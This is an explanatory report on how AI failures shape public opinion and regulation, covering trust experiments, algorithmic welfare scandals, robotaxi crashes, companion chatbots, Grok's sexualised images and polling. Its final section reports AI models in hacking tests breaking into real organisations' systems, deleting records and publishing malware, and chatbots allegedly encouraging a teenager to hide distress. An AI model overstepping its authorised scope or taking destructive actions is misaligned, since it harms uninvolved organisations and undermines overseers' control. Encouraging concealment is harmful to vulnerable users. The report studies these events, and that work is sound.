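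*Human Learning about AI*, by the economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), is the primary paper on this kind of error. They hypothesize that people judge how hard a task is for an AI by how hard it would be for a human. People would then take a failure on a task humans find easy as proof that the AI is generally incompetent, and a success on a hard one as proof that it is generally brilliant. Their lab experiments found that this distorts people's expectations and can lead them to use AI too little or too much. They also ran a field experiment with a parenting-advice chatbot. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?*, equally unhelpful answers reduced users' trust more when they looked less like what users expected.

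A newer experiment did not find the effect on behaviour. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid real money to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

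More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. But bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers designed the study to detect a difference of about five cents, so it could have missed a smaller one. On a separate survey question, expectations of AI's usefulness fell slightly more after errors on easy diagrams. The pattern of errors was also simple enough for participants to learn, and Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a strange tool if they can predict it.

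The bids show little sign of panic about errors in general. If the tool had kept its demonstrated success rate, a chance to use it would have been worth about 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five. Bids fell by only 6 cents, although the value fell by 20. Participants were cautious from the beginning, perhaps partly because they had to write the instructions themselves.

### Does lost trust become support for rules?

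Someone who stops trusting AI can stop using it without wanting a law. Longoni and colleagues measured expected errors, willingness to apply for services and trust in agencies, but not demand for rules. Most of the evidence so far also comes from what people said minutes after reading a few paragraphs. Like Slovic's students, they were mostly judging events they had not lived through, and the researchers did not question them again weeks later. A real failure brings repeated coverage and a dispute over blame, and either could make the effect larger or smaller. Greater familiarity with AI may also have changed the effect since *Algorithmic Transference* appeared in October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT.

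In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Agreement that AI requires regulation averaged 5.28 out of 7, ranging from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China. People who saw AI as a risk were more likely to agree, but trust in government was not significantly related to agreement.

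Trust in government did affect who people wanted to make the rules. Participants chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals that differed in their purpose, who would write them and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. A proposal was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen if it put safety ahead of innovation, and about 3 points more likely if governments rather than technology firms developed it. This preference for government rules was stronger among people who trusted their government. If these patterns hold after a failure, an incident that makes AI look dangerous and officials look incompetent would leave more people wanting rules and fewer wanting the government to write them, much as happened in Britain over BSE.

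Lundgren and Tallberg had not registered their exploratory analyses of trust in advance, and an American survey points the other way. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used answers from 1,099 adults in 2023. With other attitudes held constant, people who trusted government more were more likely to support slowing AI development and banning some advanced AI. The researchers had registered the survey's method in advance, but not these hypotheses.

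That finding depends heavily on how the researchers define trust and what they hold constant. Two of the three questions in their trust index are about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, and people who think rules would work have more reason to want them. When only the question about trusting governments is used, the association shrinks to 0.08 standard deviations for both policies. Without any adjustment, the correlation is negative, at −0.28 for slowing AI and −0.20 for bans. People who trust governments also tend to trust AI and the companies that make it, so as a group they are less worried. The American data therefore don't show that a failure that reduces trust in the government would also reduce demand for rules.

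Both surveys had similar results for perceived risk. In the American one, each additional standard deviation of perceived risk was associated with 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing AI and 0.59 more for bans. These associations were much stronger than those for any kind of trust. If a failure raised perceived risk by half a point on the seven-point scale, and the whole association were causal, support for bans would rise by about 0.3 points, also out of seven. The true effect is probably smaller, because the risk questions were about harm to future generations and human extinction, and people who already want a ban are likely to agree that AI poses those risks.

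In the American survey, people who distrusted AI companies were more likely to support slowing AI, as the earlier research on regulation would predict, but across the seven countries distrust of technology firms did not predict support for regulation. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a German survey of 1,506 people from June 2023 and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the European Union's planned AI rules were adequate.

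### Do worries about present and future harms compete?

Even if a failure raises support for rules, people may only want rules against that kind of failure. Critics have long argued that debate about existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, distracts from harms such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read either no headlines or five about existential risks, present harms or benefits, and then rated what AI might do.

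Headlines about existential risk made participants see AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. The strongest sign that they drew concern away from those harms came in the second experiment, where participants who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

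News of a present harm, such as an early AI failure, could make people more or less worried about extreme risks from future AI. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments included a group that read only about present harms, but their paper focuses on the distraction hypothesis, which concerns the reverse effect, and reports no effect size for this one. Their data are public, so another researcher could calculate it.

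The answer may depend on the kind of failure. Algorithmic transference suggests that concern should spread from one AI system to others, perhaps including future ones, and deliberate misconduct like Ezal's might spread it furthest. But if Dreyfuss and Raux are right, a system that makes a silly mistake will seem less capable in general, and people may find it harder to believe that its successors could be capable enough to pose extreme risks. A chatbot that gives absurd medical advice could therefore increase support for rules on medical chatbots while making an AI catastrophe seem less plausible.

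Individuals can worry about both deepfakes and human extinction, but governments may have to choose which to address first. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's findings concern individuals and do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A legislature that spends its only free month on a deepfake bill, for example, has to postpone work on extinction risk.

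## Which AI failures have already led to rules?

AI failures have led to rules on driverless cars, companion chatbots and fake nude images, but most of these rules cover only the kind of harm that caused the outcry. Broader duties have come more slowly. For example, the European Union postponed some of its most important ones in the same law that banned "nudification" apps.

### Government algorithms in the Netherlands and Australia

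For years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud. From 2013 it chose which claims to check using a self-learning model, which treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials then interpreted the law so harshly that a family could lose its whole benefit over a small error. A BBC report reproduced in Statewatch's *Netherlands* (2021) describes parents who had to repay tens of thousands of euros over mistakes such as missing signatures. DutchNews' *Over 1,100 children of childcare benefit victims taken into care* (2021) counts children taken into care from 2015 to 2020, but doesn't show how many would have gone into care anyway. The model only influenced whom officials checked, so better software alone would not have prevented the scandal.

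A Dutch parliamentary inquiry called the childcare benefits affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the next election in March. Compensation has taken far longer. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports that by October 2026 about 70,000 people had come forward and the state had recognised 44,000 as victims. The budget was approaching €12 billion, or about €270,000 per recognised parent, although some of that pays for administration and other support.

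The compensation scheme has itself become a failure. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), a newspaper investigation found that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and that senior officials had ignored warnings, which delayed help for real victims. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that the responsible minister warned in September that the scheme could miss its end-2027 target. The state's liability may also grow. Parliamentary questions from van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, concern a November ruling that the state is liable for harm to the children of one affected parent.

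Trust in Dutch politics fell sharply around the time of the resignation. The share of people who gave the government a passing grade dropped from two thirds in October 2020 to 46% in April 2021, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Much less confidence in Dutch politics after allowance scandal, stalling formation* (2021). People who had lost confidence often mentioned the scandal, but they also mentioned the stalled talks on a new government. Trust had also been unusually high before the fall, because it had jumped at the beginning of the pandemic. NL Times' *Confidence in Dutch parliament fell sharply during second Covid year* (2022) puts trust in the lower house at 41% in 2017–19, 53% in 2020 and 42% in 2021, so the fall mostly reversed the earlier rise.

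The slow response to the benefits scandal may have damaged public trust as much as the original injustice did. Leiden University (2021) found that only three in ten respondents trusted the national government that September, and suggested the "slow and inadequate response" to the scandal as one reason. By 2025, trust in the lower house had fallen to 25%, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in politicians and parliament in 2025 at lowest level since 2012*. Two more governments had collapsed by then, so the scandal can explain only part of the decline. Trust in civil servants, who had run the benefits system, was higher, at 47%.

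The scandal led mainly to a public register of government algorithms, which MPs had asked for when they debated the affair. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025) says that the register opened in 2022 and had grown to 1,000 entries. Registration is not legally required. Officials advised that a legal requirement would be slow to introduce and would need an expensive supervisor, and the ministry preferred self-regulation. Ministers were relying on the EU's AI Act for binding rules. They told the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, that from August 2026 the Act would require users of new high-risk AI systems to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. The EU has since postponed this to December 2027.

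Australia's Robodebt scheme used only simple arithmetic. From 2016 the government divided a benefit claimant's yearly income by 26 and assumed that they had earned that amount every fortnight. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half, the system would calculate that they had earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. The government would then demand money they didn't owe unless they could produce old payslips.

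Government lawyers warned in 2014 that Australia's Robodebt scheme might be unlawful. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated under the scheme was unlawful, and the next year it promised to refund A$721 million. After a change of government, a royal commission in July 2023 called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

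The royal commission also recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The government accepted the idea but was still consulting on the framework at the end of 2024. A separate privacy law will require agencies and many companies to disclose their use of automated decisions from 10 December 2026, almost ten years after the first complaints about Robodebt. Trust in government barely changed, perhaps because most Australians never received a Robodebt letter. In the Australian Election Study, the share of people who thought those in government could be trusted was 26% in 2016, 25% in 2019 and 30% in 2022.

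### Two self-driving car accidents

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, and the employee responsible for monitoring the road was looking at a phone.

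Arizona's regulators had asked Uber for almost no information, so it had little to withhold. The company had moved its cars there in late 2016 after California cancelled their registrations because Uber was testing without a permit. Arizona's governor, who had welcomed Uber, suspended its tests eight days after the death. The safety board blamed the employee, Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's weak oversight, but prosecutors charged only the employee. Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020.

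No federal law followed the accident, which may have helped to block a permissive bill. The House had passed that bill in 2017 to let companies put many more driverless cars on the road, but it died in the Senate the next year. In 2021 the federal road safety regulator began requiring companies to report crashes, partly because of accidents involving ordinary cars with driver assistance. It narrowed that requirement in 2025, after companies complained about the burden.

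The collision that ended Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's staff told journalists and officials about the first impact but did not point out the dragging. They played regulators a video and hoped it would show what had happened without further explanation, but a poor internet connection kept some viewers from seeing all of it, according to the company's own lawyers.

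California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. The state could act that quickly because companies already needed permits, much as the 1902 licensing law had made it easier to respond to the Cutter incident. Cruise withdrew all its cars nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it later paid a criminal fine for filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The injury alone would probably not have destroyed the company, since a human driver had caused the first impact.

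In surveys by AAA, the American motoring association, the share of drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% soon after Herzberg's death. There was no similar rise after the Cruise collision. The share was 68% in early 2023, before the collision, and 66% in early 2024. In San Francisco, the political group GrowSF found that support for robotaxis rose from 44% just before the collision to 67% in July 2025.

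Cruise's rival Waymo therefore seems to have escaped most of the blame, although the experiments on algorithmic transference suggest it would receive some. People in San Francisco could ride in a Waymo and judge for themselves, and they had seen the state remove Cruise. By February 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas, including the one where Herzberg died. California still requires permits, and since July 2026 its police have been able to send a company a formal notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law. These rules have stayed in place during rapid growth, as aviation's rules did.

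### Chatbots and young people

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother sued Character.AI and Google that October, and both companies agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to hide his distress from them. OpenAI denied responsibility in court. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and a settlement does not establish what part a chatbot played.

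New York and California passed the first laws on companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends or partners. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind people regularly that they are talking to a machine. California's law, in effect since January 2026, adds protections for children, including reminders to take breaks, and lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

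Companies accepted these duties more readily than broader ones. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, withdrew its support for the California bill after legislators removed independent audits and made other concessions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill and, on the same day, vetoed a stricter one that would have kept children from using companion chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harms. He said the stricter bill might amount to a complete ban for minors. Two weeks later, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots anyway, so in at least one case the threat of lawsuits led a company to do more than the law required.

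The state of Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. They accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to win users' trust and then reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people to plan violence. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), which contrasts this with the 42 attorneys general who joined the litigation against Meta in 2023.

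OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system could be perfect, and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It had launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the allegations may all predate that launch, which could help OpenAI's defence. But Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

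### Sexualised fake images

Around New Year 2026, users of Elon Musk's social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to put real women into bikinis and sexual poses, and Grok posted the results in public. The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a statistical model to estimate a total of about 3 million, including images of men and children. About 23,000 of those probably showed children, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026). Grok's owner restricted the feature only after an outcry.

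The EU could respond quickly because a suitable bill was already going through parliament. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission had proposed changes to the AI Act, mainly to simplify it and postpone some duties. In March 2026 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) added a ban on nudification and approved the package by 569 votes to 45, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) describes the agreement that followed in May as a response to global outrage over Grok. The final vote in June was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

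The same law moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The affected uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to Mondaq. For AI built into regulated products, the duties apply from August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments, which had made compliance harder than expected. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) also cites sustained pressure from industry.

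The Commission had proposed this delay weeks before the outcry over Grok, so the outcry did not cause it. But the outcry may have made the delay easier to pass, because a popular ban gave MEPs a reason to support the whole package. In the debate quoted in the European Parliament's *AI Act*, one of the two MEPs in charge told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", and the other said he was proud that parliament had fought for the ban.

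The ban is fairly narrow. It covers AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also covers general-purpose systems if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken adequate precautions. The images must be realistic and must show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. The regulation explicitly excludes partial nudity that shows neither. The ban therefore seems not to cover a picture of a colleague in a bikini, although pictures like that were a large part of what people objected to in January.

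Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but enforcement started slowly. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the ban's first morning. The ten had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Mantzarlis and a colleague uploaded an AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites. None rejected it, and six produced a nude image for free. The test can't prove the sites broke the law, because the person in the picture did not exist, but it suggests their safeguards are weak.

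Some governments were not ready either. A week before the ban began, the Austrian Green party said in a press release that three member states still lacked the basis to enforce it (Grüne, 2026). Austria had not named an authority, though the deadline was August 2025. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The article quotes the Green MEP Lena Schilling, herself a victim of deepfakes: "A ban that nobody enforces is like a speed limit without speed cameras". One day is too short to judge any law, but in *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) point to the lasting difficulty that most of the harm happens on small sites, often outside the EU.

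### Why narrow rules came first

| Failure | When it became widely known | Rule that followed | When the rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | early 2017 | Disclosure of automated decisions | December 2026 |
| Uber, Tempe | March 2018 | Federal crash reporting | June 2021, narrowed in 2025 |
| Dutch benefits scandal | 2018–19 | EU rights assessments for high-risk AI | Postponed to December 2027 |
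| Cruise, San Francisco | October 2023 | Police notices to driverless-car companies | July 2026 |
| Companion chatbots | October 2024 | New York and California laws | November 2025 and January 2026 |
| Grok images | January 2026 | EU nudification ban | December 2026 |

Most of these rules had other causes too. The EU, for example, would have regulated high-risk AI without the Dutch scandal. But in both of the fastest responses, journalists could name or picture the victims, many of them young, and almost nobody would defend the product in public. The remedy was also easy to describe and cost large companies little. A 2025 American law that requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours, including AI-generated ones, fits the same pattern, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2.

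Identifiable victims were not enough by themselves to produce rules. The Dutch and Australian governments harmed far more people than the cars did, and many of the victims testified in public, but general rules on automated decisions have been the slowest to arrive. Each government would have had to restrict itself. Each could also respond to the anger by compensating victims, which left officials free to use similar systems. The EU's high-risk duties were delayed for a different reason. They burden thousands of ordinary businesses, which had good reason to lobby against them, while nudification apps had few respectable defenders.

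There is little sign that any of these rules grew into the general safety duties that now apply to frontier AI. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. That September California passed a law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. But EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act's duties by the end of 2023, before the chatbot lawsuits and the Grok images, and the older failures in the table did not involve general-purpose models. California's law followed an expert report on what future models might do. Lawmakers adopted both sets of duties without a disaster to prompt them, as they did the American acid rain programme.

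The lawsuits against OpenAI come closest to connecting the two kinds of risk. The states complain about harm to children and about AI agents that broke into other companies' systems, and Idaho's suit warns of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". If a court agrees, its order will bind only OpenAI, which may give the company a reason to want the same rules for everyone. Meta agreed to stronger protections for children in an $18 billion settlement in August 2026, and according to Fortune it quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones.

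## Did the AI incidents of 2026 change public opinion or the law?

The AI incidents of 2026 changed what politicians and company leaders argued about, but they had no clear effect on how much harm Americans expected from AI in their own lives. By early December, they had not led to a federal law. Before the first incident became public, most Americans already wanted AI companies to be more careful, which left little room for that demand to grow.

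The incidents were security tests that went wrong. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged that models they were testing had entered the computer systems of real organisations.

### The disclosures of July to September

AI companies test how well their models can hack so that they know what safeguards to add before release. In a typical test, the model must break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. The AI company usually runs the model without the safeguards that would stop a customer from using it this way, and relies instead on cutting the test off from the internet.

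On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test and reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that this prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to check 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of those runs, Claude had entered the systems of three organisations. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July. By then it had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

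The known harm was limited. In the case Anthropic considered most serious, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data, and Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records. In another case, the model Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site removed it about an hour later.

More cases followed. On 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test. Meta then confirmed a break-in by one of its models, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked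 three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported break-ins by Google's Gemini. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million records of its models' work and found nothing else as serious.

### A dispute about the cause

Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents within six weeks. In July it said they were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the exercise. In September it said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them carry on.

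The change was based partly on experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and gave it stronger signs that its targets were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had pursued goals beyond the task, worked with other models or tried to hide what they did.

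A company investigating its own product has an interest in the result. The later explanation is easier to believe because it is less flattering, but it also means the first public account was too reassuring, as the British government's was over BSE. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate all four incidents with access to Anthropic's records and staff.

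Some sceptics thought the companies were exaggerating. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asks whether the disclosure was partly marketing, since a model that can break into a company looks impressive. It also points out that the hacks would not have happened without prompting. Testers did tell the models to attack something, but nobody told them to attack these victims. People could therefore blame careless testers, unreliable models or publicity-seeking companies, and only the first two explanations suggest a need for new safety rules.

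### Polls before and after

Some polls published after the disclosures measured opinion before them. On 18 August, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported Pew Research Center's finding that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. Pew had surveyed people between 22 and 28 June. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that used random samples. All five found more negative views than positive ones, but four had finished before OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July.

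The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac University, which asked Americans in March and September whether AI would do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives. *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that 55% expected more harm in March, up 11 points from a year earlier. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports 53% in September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. If the March poll was about as precise, the true change was probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. Opinion therefore moved much more in the year before the incidents than in the months around them.

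Quinnipiac also asked twice about data centres, which house the computers AI runs on. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that the share who would oppose one in their community rose from 65% to 72%. The increase is probably real, but the article links the backlash to rising electricity prices, which have little to do with hacking.

No other pollster here asked an identical question before and after July, so the remaining comparisons are rougher. Three polls asked about the speed of AI development:

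- In February, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).
- In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought development was too fast.
- In October, a poll by the Associated Press and NORC put the figure at 64%, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

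The Pew poll let people say they were not sure, and 16% did, which probably lowered its figure. YouGov polls volunteers rather than a random sample. Even so, these polls show no sign of a rise.

Demand for caution was also high well before July. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll from December 2025 in which 8 in 10 voters preferred careful AI development to rapid development. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 81% put safety ahead of innovation. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* describes a June survey in which 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. That figure may be too high, because the institute campaigns for AI regulation and people tend to agree with the statements in agree-or-disagree questions.

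| Question | Before the disclosures | After | Comparison | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March) | 53% (September) | Same question | Bloomberg Government; Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Would oppose a local data centre | 65% (March) | 72% (September) | Same question | Claims Journal |
| AI is developing too fast | 63% (February), 71% (May) | 64% (October) | Similar question, different pollsters | Pew Research Center; YouGov; Fortune |
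| Caution or safety should come first | 80% (December 2025) | 81% (September) | Similar question, voters then all adults | Balara; Claims Journal |
| Want a specific control on AI | 86%, off switch (June) | 86%, independent standards (September) | Different questions | AI Policy Institute; Quinnipiac University Poll |

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. This question is better than simply asking whether people support standards, because it mentions a drawback. But slower development mainly affects AI companies, and people might answer differently if the standards made the products they use more expensive.

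Other September polls also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% chose slowing development and another 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most people wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worried about models acting on their own to harm people. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll covered in International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026), nearly three in four said technology companies were not doing enough to prevent harm.

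The incidents may have raised fear of a disaster without changing what people expected in their daily lives. A person could reasonably expect a chatbot to stay useful to them while its successors become dangerous. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but Quinnipiac gives no earlier figure for that question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a poll taken on 18–21 September, and its headline suggests that some kinds of worry grew.

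Even so, people worried more about humans misusing AI than about the kind of failure in the news. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) doing the harm.

### Who should write the rules?

Americans distrusted both AI companies and the government. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that in Pew's February survey of 5,119 adults, 67% did not trust the government to regulate AI and 59% did not trust companies. Gallup found that only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. In September, 74% told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. The difference between 59% and 74% does not show that the incidents reduced trust, because people may trust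 a company more than its leaders.

If distrust of the government was still at 67% in September, at least 53% of Americans (86 + 67 − 100) supported independent standards but did not trust the government to regulate AI. Some of them may have hoped that someone else would set the standards, since Quinnipiac did not say who would. In an earlier CBS News poll, two thirds doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. By October, 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling the issue, though people can distrust a president without distrusting the officials who would enforce a law.

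The parties may also have moved apart. In the spring, Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center called the lack of partisan division over AI "particularly striking". In YouGov's May poll, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. In the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought so. The switch in pollster could explain some of that change, but Republicans may also have been following Trump, who spoke against slowing AI down in September. Large majorities in both parties still wanted the government to keep AI under human control.

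### Were people in more danger?

Few Americans directly experienced what the companies disclosed. In *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, Edelman compares polls that the research group Epoch AI ran with Ipsos in June and September and finds no detectable increase in the share of adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This suggests the fears in September did not come from a wave of hacking against ordinary people.

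This does not show that the fears were unreasonable. The test incidents affected organisations rather than households, and people may not know when someone has stolen their data from a company. Small increases are also hard to detect. If the share of people reporting an incident rose from 10% to 12% between two polls of 1,000 people each, that increase of a fifth could easily be chance. More importantly, the survival question was about future systems, and experience of hacking so far cannot settle whether those will be safe.

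The September poll was also too early to reflect most of the autumn's attacks. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw "a marked rise" from September onwards. The centre said AI had made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Nobody knows how many of these attacks involved AI.

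Criminals directed these attacks, unlike the test incidents. Most Americans told Quinnipiac they feared this kind of harm more, and the attacks have identifiable victims. If experience of harm affects opinion, polls from the winter should show the effect more clearly than those from September.

AI use was growing before the incidents, even as more people expected AI to do harm. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 51% of respondents had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% a year earlier, while the share who had never used AI fell from 33% to 27%. The share who expected harm rose by 11 points over the same year.

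### Calls for a slowdown

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure and two days before Anthropic's, more than 1,100 AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. By 31 August Anthropic wanted the whole industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way of controlling the pace of development "as soon as possible". In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to slow development of the most advanced models. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported his call.

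Trump's position kept shifting. On 14 September he called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Two weeks later he held a White House lunch with technology executives, who agreed to have third parties assess the safety of their models and to tighten their internal controls. According to Claims Journal, these voluntary measures took the place of new federal rules. In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as the United States did not fall far behind China, Reuters reported. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

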